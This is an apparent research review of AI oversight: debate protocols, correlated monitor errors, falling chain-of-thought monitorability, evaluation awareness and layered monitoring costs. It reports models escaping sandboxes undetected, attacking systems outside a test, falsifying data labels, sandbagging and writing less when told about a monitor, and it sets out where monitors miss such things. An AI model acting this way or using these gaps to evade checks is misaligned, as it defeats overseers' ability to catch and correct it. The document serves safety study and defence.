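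Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this protocol, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can break its claim into subclaims that it knows how to answer and that support the claim robustly. They also prove that against any dishonest prover, some honest estimator wins on average, with a comparable amount of computing if there are few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the proof is only useful for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

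The robustness condition, called stability, limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two-thirds of them do. It has ρ = 50 if only 50 out of 99 do, because a single bad study would reverse the result.

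When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but in practice it would discard some correct work, which adds to the burden of oversight.

The proof also assumes that human judgement is correct at the final step, and it describes where training should end up without showing that training gets there. The conditions on the subclaims are strict. With ρ = 4 and three layers of subclaims, guaranteeing correct answers at least 95% of the time requires each condition to hold on all but about one question in 25,600. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

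Li and colleagues reach a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In their protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not just on average. The opponent can either object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim at random, with odds that the protocol sets. At each layer it has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so the chance of exposing a false claim over d layers is at least 1 in ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three layers, that is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim rests on 99 papers, checking everything in those three layers would take nearly a million checks.

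They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses only human verdicts and no other information about how people judge. The amount of supervision required therefore grows by a factor of ρ with every layer between the claim and something a person can check. As a model's work moves further from what people can judge directly, even an ideal debate requires more supervision.

### What debate experiments have found

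Early experiments showed that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. The benefit usually shrinks or disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters can, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings under the main prompts, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points compared with letting the proposer argue alone. It had no effect in the other two.

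The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so the judge could skip the rebuttals to save compute.

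The best recent evidence on human judges is moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge disputes about unfamiliar science and technology, argued by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser brought no improvement. When several people judged and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are real, but judges chose between only two options, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

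AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started far ahead of the human judges, so arguments had less room to raise their scores and more room to lower them.

Training is a tougher test than judging a finished debate, because a model in training has thousands of chances to learn what its judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed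 about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

The researchers had to limit the critic's replies to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every exchange regardless of who was right. They think this probably happens by default. The limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated objection properly. Mathematics problems have short answers that researchers can verify, so the same balance may be harder to find for open-ended work.

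Debate may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together. For one pair of advisers, this approach beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The strongest models tend to be wrong about the same things, so a stronger monitor could close the capability gap but still miss mistakes it shares with the model it oversees.

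Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

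Oversight is weaker when a monitor shares a model's misconceptions, because it won't flag the errors they cause. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad actions, and the second misses 60% of the ones the first missed (invented figures). Together they miss 12%, not the 4% they would miss if their errors were unrelated. A third monitor that missed 60% of what got past the first two would only bring this down to about 7%.

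A majority vote among several models can cost more to run than the best model alone and still be less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

Shared errors also distort scores. In Goel and colleagues' tests, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

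Differences between models can make a weak supervisor more useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing their supervisors' 79.2%. The gains were greatest when the two models' mistakes differed most.

A developer choosing a monitor may therefore have to trade off its ability against its independence. Another copy of the agent would be as capable as the agent, but it would probably share most of the agent's blind spots. These studies mainly tested multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how much shared blind spots matter for monitoring agents. For example, a monitor that would make the same legal error as the agent could still notice that the agent had borrowed an engineer's password.

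### Does difficulty follow the level or the gap?

Oversight gets harder mostly because of the gap between the overseer and the model, rather than the model's capability itself, as far as the evidence can separate the two. When Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with a weaker judge, it learned to exploit the judge faster, and a further round of debate made up for this. The wider gap required more oversight, even though the model had started out no more capable.

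The straight-line part of the game model shows when the level matters as well. Suppose the overseer's skill rises by s_G points for each point of general ability, and the overseen model's by s_H. If the overseer's general ability is L points above some starting level and the gap is D, then

overseer's lead = A + (s_G − s_H) × L − s_H × D.

When the two slopes are equal, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the gap but not on L. Suppose A = 400 and the gap stays at 200 points. If the overseer gains half a point of skill per point of ability while the overseen model gains a full point, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 76% to 50% after both improve by 400 points of ability. With the slopes swapped, it rises from 85% to 95%.

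The overseer gained faster than the model it supervised in three of the four games, so a constant capability gap would become easier to manage in those games as models improve. The overseer gained more slowly in Backdoor Code, the game closest to the code review that developers need. These results don't establish which side would gain faster in real work.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as the models producing answers became stronger, a weak checker and a stronger one both rejected fewer wrong answers, and the stronger checker's advantage shrank. Because the checkers stayed the same, the models' capability and their lead over the checkers grew together, so the result can't separate the effects of the two. But it suggests that a somewhat better checker adds less protection against a strong model than against a weak one.

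A developer can keep the capability gap between its models and its AI monitors roughly constant by upgrading both. This should limit the difficulty of oversight on tasks with good checkers, provided that newer models remain as easy to monitor and the monitors don't share too many of the models' mistakes. People improve much more slowly. Wherever a human has to make the final judgement without better tools, every gain in the model's capability widens the gap, so it no longer matters whether the difficulty comes from the capability or the gap.

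## Are newer models harder to test and monitor?

Upgrading a monitor whenever the model improves works only if newer models provide as much usable evidence to monitors as older ones did. Until the spring of 2026, most measurements suggested that they did. Later that year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and AISI found similar changes in its own tests. Pre-release tests also became harder to build and interpret.

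### Before the summer of 2026

Much of the evidence concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that overseers could read this reasoning for signs that a model meant to misbehave. They warned that this means of oversight might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

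Guan and colleagues at OpenAI then developed a way to measure it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). An agent carries out a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the agent did. For example, the monitor might have to say whether a planted hint changed the agent's answer, which theorem it used in a proof, or whether its code cheated the tests. The score is

g² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases it clears).

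A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when the agent reasoned for longer, and much better when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions. They also found that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks, did little damage to monitorability at the scale used at the time.

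These results would be less reassuring if models could choose what their reasoning reveals. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested this in March 2026 with a benchmark called CoT-Control. Each problem comes with an instruction about the reasoning, such as not to use the word "chromosome" when working through a genetics question. A model that can't follow such an instruction would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning. Controllability is the share of cases in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

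OpenAI announced the findings in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models followed instructions about their chains of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but adds that most models stayed below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times.

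One warning sign in the study was that, among models with publicly available weights, larger ones had more control over their reasoning. But reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut that control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's newer and more capable GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its reasoning at a length of 10,000 characters, barely more than the 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

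OpenAI promised to report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier models for as long as it relied on reading their reasoning. It also said it aimed to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, because this could make the text less informative.

AISI was less confident that the good results would last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full version of AISI's May report, examines five things that oversight draws on: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations, the way it stores memories, and training it to report honestly on itself. For each, the report considers what overseers rely on, how that could degrade and what might preserve it.

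They warned that oversight would probably erode without effective intervention, a forecast based on interviews, published research and AISI's own analysis. In a personal note alongside the report, Taylor called oversight at the time "pretty decent" because overseers could usually catch AIs that deliberately did something bad. Taylor suspected that oversight was still in an easy phase, and thought rising capability was the main reason it might get harder.

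### GPT-6 Astra

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, alongside better behaviour on most tests. The card includes measurements by both OpenAI and AISI.

| Measure | Measured by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that follows an instruction about its form or content (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
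| The same ability, on a different test | AISI | 48% | 93% |
| 50% time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI compares reasoning of similar length because longer reasoning is harder to control. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored only 1.7% on OpenAI's test. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning and still answered the question correctly.

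The time horizon in the third row measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down steps. It matters because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't check steps the model doesn't write down. AISI warned that its estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent check on a wider range of tasks, found a similar 50% horizon, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimated horizon at 80% success was between one and two minutes, so an unwritten plan that has to work 80% of the time must be far simpler than the 50% horizon suggests.

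One reader of that estimate argued that even four minutes of silent planning is enough for an agent to consider escaping and pick harmless-looking first steps, and that it could repeat this throughout a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for long-term planning against good monitors, but called the trend extremely concerning.

OpenAI also ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of this decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes almost empty. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons at length, but it persists in two test environments.

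Monitors given only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hints that had influenced them. But monitors given both reasoning and actions, the kind OpenAI uses for Astra in deployment, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI then tested how well monitors work when a model has a reason to hide. It told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra about this monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught a smaller share of the successful attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that misbehaviour requiring a lot of thought would still leave traces.

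Axios observed in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. It is hard to tell how much safer they are, because some measures of behaviour depend on monitoring. OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, part of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognises.

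Missed cases could explain the whole drop only if the monitor now missed more than half of what it used to catch. Astra also does better on tests that measure outcomes. In simulated office work without extra instructions about when to ask for approval, 3.4% of its runs ended in an unwanted outcome such as an unauthorised purchase, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Astra very probably does behave better, but we can't tell how much better from the flags alone.

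### AISI's results of December 2026

AISI published its own measurements on 2 December. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. Together with the September figures, this puts the increase at roughly seven- to ninefold.

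AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If every other run counts as an attempt, it got out undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32%, so it was not the hardest to catch. The monitor also caught nearly all the exits that required the most complex operations.

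The measure combines how often a model gets out with how often the monitor notices. If a monitor misses half of all successful exits, a model that gets out in 30% of its attempts would score 15%, and one that gets out in 90% would score 45%, although the monitor is no worse at catching the second model. The figures therefore show that such a monitor offers less protection against Mythos 5.2 than against earlier models, but not that it misses a larger share of successful exits.

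Monitors also catch less sabotage when they can't read a model's reasoning. In the independent tests of Astra, researchers used it as a monitor to look for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of cases when it could see both reasoning and actions, but only 54% when it could see actions alone. AISI's sandbox results suggest that it is risky for companies to log only what their agents do.

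AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But it saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than its predecessor.

### Models that recognise a test

A pre-release test is informative only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it would in use. Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, and such remarks are more common in newer models. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, they appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's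 figure was 50.6%.

AISI's December results include an even higher rate. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. These tests differ too much to combine into a single growth rate, because a staged dilemma is more likely to make a model suspect a test than an ordinary coding task is.

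The counts also depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. A model that reasons more briefly may mention the test less often even if it is just as aware of it. Astra reasons more briefly than Sol, so the increase from 2.8% to 9.6% may understate the real change.

Awareness of being tested is a problem only if it affects behaviour. OpenAI checked for this effect by leaving out every task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, a slightly larger reduction than the 53% across all tasks. This is good evidence that stated awareness does not explain Astra's improvement, but the check can't rule out awareness that the model never stated.

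In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless said that, given the high awareness and the three-day testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

Evaluation awareness can make bad results hard to interpret too. AISI placed Astra in simulated cyber tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation.

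If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets aren't real, the test overstates the danger. But AISI points to earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped. So a model's remark that "this is only a test" is a poor reason to dismiss what it does next.

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI simulated coding tasks by replaying past conversations between its staff and Codex and letting the new model write the next turn, while another model imitated the tools. A judge asked to pick the real version chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulations were close to realistic, but the method requires many past conversations and a convincing imitation of every tool, and outside testers will often have neither.

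A model that knows it is being tested could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then also told them to avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

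The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none of these mistakes from either model. That weakness existed before Astra, but a more specialised monitor had made up for it. OpenAI had ordered the sandbagging, so these results measure ability and don't show whether Astra would do it unprompted. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

### Tests that models have outgrown

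Even when a model performs as well as it can, its ability can be hard to measure if the test is too easy. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so one extra success raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points.

Harder tests take a long time to build. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but that may have been a single fast run, since Help Net Security gives its median time as 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours.

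The five months were still useful because AISI saw the models run experiments and build their own tools in ways it had not seen on any earlier range. An easier test would have missed this important change. But a solved test only sets a lower limit on ability. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and it would need a harder range to learn how much more these models can do.

The independent estimate of Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is very uncertain because the test has few tasks left that Astra fails. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 sets of tasks, compared with four sets for GPT-5.5. The researchers fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses, and locating its 50% point requires tasks that the model fails. On the 31 sets with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the length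 of any task in the suite.

They then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the estimate by a factor of eight, to 19 minutes. The assumption is sensible, since Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, but the lower estimate depends on tasks that nobody has written.

Better safety training can also make models harder to test. Astra refuses more biology questions than earlier models did on some of OpenAI's tests, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether it knows the answer. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, it answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, but counting refusals as correct raises its score to 90%. Experts scored 80%, which OpenAI uses as its warning level, so OpenAI can't tell from this test whether Astra exceeds that level. As a precaution, OpenAI assumes it does,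 which may mean restricting the model unnecessarily.

Some gaps in testing come from limits on testers' time and access rather than from the model. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for only two days. AISI ran out of time for its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. In long cyber runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI needed were missing. Developers could fix these problems by giving testers more time and better access, however capable the model is.

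### Capability or design?

Models seem to become harder to monitor partly because they become more capable. A more capable model can solve more of a problem without writing out its steps, just as a good mathematician skips steps that a beginner has to work out on paper.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, supports this. Its researchers studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. They found that models can do more without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity. The base model is what a developer has after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to each word that actually came next,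 then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better at almost everything, so they can hardly avoid this effect without giving up progress. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish the figures for their own models.

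Capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra's jump was much larger than the earlier trend implied. Using data up to April 2026, the independent researchers had predicted that the time horizon without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached or came close to 30 minutes in September 2026.

A design change could explain such a jump. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes also increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that runs its calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This lets it work out more before it writes anything.

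The CoT-Control study found in March that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their written reasoning, but in Astra this control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase, and fairly confident that directly grading the chain of thought did not either. In the November study, both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently depends on the model or on how the developer does it.

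Control rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in Astra. The growth looks steadier in odds than in percentages, because the odds of success rose about elevenfold at the first step and eightfold at the second. That would fit an ability that grows gradually with capability and has only now become visible. But these models were also trained differently, and GPT-5.4 had almost no more control than GPT-5.2 despite being more capable. Results from three models by one developer aren't enough to tell whether the growth came from capability or from training.

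Neither stand-in directly measures whether a model can evade a monitor. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitoring. The general trend also has exceptions. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning predicted its actions better than earlier models' reasoning predicted theirs, and DERWENT escaped AISI's sandbox undetected less often than the older Mythos 5.2 did. Training probably explains part of such differences, as it seemed to in AISI's study of cheating.

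If training can reduce monitorability, it may also be able to restore it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool. They tried it on three models that researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, for instance by compressing their reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three.

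Developers could also use a smaller model that reasons at length. Earlier OpenAI research found that such a model is easier to monitor and can sometimes perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, but it needs more computing power.

OpenAI is looking for the causes of the decline and hopes to reverse it, its researcher Tomek Korbak wrote in a post quoted by The Stack. The company has also said that it will not accept further losses beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Control over reasoning looks like the more promising target, because training has both raised and lowered it. The ability to work without writing will be harder to remove. A developer can train a model to explain itself more fully, but a model that can solve a 30-minute problem without writing out its reasoning will keep that ability.

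## What does monitoring cost in compute and engineering?

Monitors catch more when they can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but reading the reasoning takes more computing power. A monitor about as capable as the agent could double the cost of running it, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026. Developers can avoid most of that expense by running cheap monitors on nearly everything and expensive ones only on what the cheap ones flag.

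### How OpenAI's layers fit together

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system of this kind. It has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, and people respond at the end.

Layer 0 consists of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. This takes very little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI is still working out whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also samples the traffic they don't flag.

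Layer 1 is the reviewing model, which receives the same context the agent had when it acted. Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI runs two versions. A security investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Layer 3, which OpenAI reserves for sensitive work, compares the agent's record with network logs, system data and earlier incidents. A network log records a connection to an outside server whether or not the agent mentioned it.

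Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes, as internal Codex traffic does.

Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI therefore requires more monitoring for more capable models, based on its judgement of the danger rather than a measurement of it.

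High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes of being raised, but they can be raised well after the agent acts. For Codex and frontier training, the reviewer may not check until the end of a turn, which can be long. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped.

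Frequent checks on a long task require much more reading if each one starts from the beginning. An agent that works for ten hours would get 20 half-hourly checks, and the reviewer would read 210 half-hours of activity in total instead of 20. Reading only recent activity avoids most of this rereading, but the reviewer may then miss a plan spread over many hours. The investigator could see such a plan in the full history, but it only starts work after something has raised a flag.

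Monitoring runs alongside training, so it doesn't hold training up, but an agent can do harm before anyone has reviewed its actions. Some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI also leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, because reducing the reward might teach the model to hide its misconduct instead of stopping. The company therefore can't reduce its spending on monitoring by penalising flagged behaviour during training, which would be the most direct way to train it out.

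### What the 20% covers

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead of an earlier version of this system at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights in training. At the time, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other inference in which Astra used tools.

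The 20% therefore applies only to inference for monitored work, which excludes ChatGPT conversations in which the model uses no tools. If monitored work made up 30% of OpenAI's inference (an invented share), monitoring would add 6% to the company's total inference. Reinforcement learning uses computing both to generate attempts at a task, which is inference, and to adjust the model's weights. If generating the attempts took two-thirds of the computing, a 20% overhead on inference would add about 13% to the run's total computing.

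OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads but doesn't say by how much. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring. The blog thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

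The 20% estimate may be out of date. In August, OpenAI described classifiers (probes) that ran on every token (word fragment) the model produced and passed only potential concerns to monitors that use more compute. By late October, frontier training and Codex ran without the probes, which would raise the overhead unless OpenAI reduced it elsewhere.

### An invented monitoring budget

Suppose a company runs a probe on all of an agent's work, at 1% of the agent's own compute. A reviewer costs 50% and runs on the tenth of the work that the probe flags. An investigator costs 300%, because it rereads the whole history and runs tests of its own, but it handles only 0.5% of the work. If c is what each monitor costs relative to the agent and f is the share of the work it runs on, then

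overhead = c_probe + f_reviewer × c_reviewer + f_investigator × c_investigator

= 1% + (10% × 50%) + (0.5% × 300%) = 7.5%.

The table shows how the total changes with the design, if the reviewer passes on the same share of what the probes flag and nothing in the random sample needs investigating.

| Design | Probes | Reviewer | Investigator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
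| Reviewer also reads a random 5% of unflagged work | 1% | 7.25% | 1.5% | 9.75% |
| Reviewer costs as much as the agent | 1% | 10% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Probes flag twice as much | 1% | 10% | 3% | 14% |
| Costlier reviewer and twice as many flags | 1% | 20% | 3% | 24% |
| No probes, and the reviewer reads everything | 0% | 50% | 1.5% | 51.5% |

Each run of the investigator takes six times as much compute as a run of the reviewer, but the reviewer still accounts for two-thirds of the starting total. False alarms from the probes add to the total by giving both later layers more to do. A model whose reasoning reveals less could also raise it, since the company might need both a stronger reviewer and probes that flag more. These numbers are invented and don't explain OpenAI's 20%, but they show that a layered system can reach that figure while reading only a fifth of the work closely.

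The cheaper design also misses more bad actions, because every layer must flag an action before a person hears about it. If the probes flag 95% of bad actions, the reviewer recognises 90% of those it reads, and the investigator confirms 95% of those, the system catches 81%. Without the probes, it would catch 85.5% but cost nearly seven times as much.

If the probes were worse than the company thought and flagged only 60% of bad actions, the whole system would catch about 51%, and even perfect later layers could catch little more than 60%. A company that doubts its probes therefore has good reason to skip them where a missed case would do the most damage. The random sample helps the company find out how good the probes are, but measuring rare failures takes a lot of traffic. If a million unflagged tasks contain 20 bad actions, a 5% sample should include one of them on average.

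### How far unit costs can fall

Monitoring can get much cheaper without becoming less accurate. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for violations of the company's policies, at first added 23% to the cost of inference. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic had cut this to about 1% by July 2026. It ran a lightweight check on all traffic and ran the expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged. *AI Safety at the Frontier* looked at research on such combinations and found that they could reduce errors as well as cost.

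Monitors for misbehaving agents probably can't match a saving that large. OpenAI's system already ran a low-compute check first when the company estimated its overhead at 20%, so the two systems' overheads differed about twentyfold even with the same basic method. The percentages refer to different traffic, but the systems also do different jobs. A misuse classifier can often judge a request or an answer by its content. An agent monitor has to decide whether an action was authorised. Logging in with an engineer's password might be routine in one task and a serious breach in another, so the monitor may need much more of the history to judge it.

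A weaker reviewer would also save money, but it would miss more cases. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. The company didn't publish detection rates, so outsiders can't work out how many more cases a cheaper reviewer would miss.

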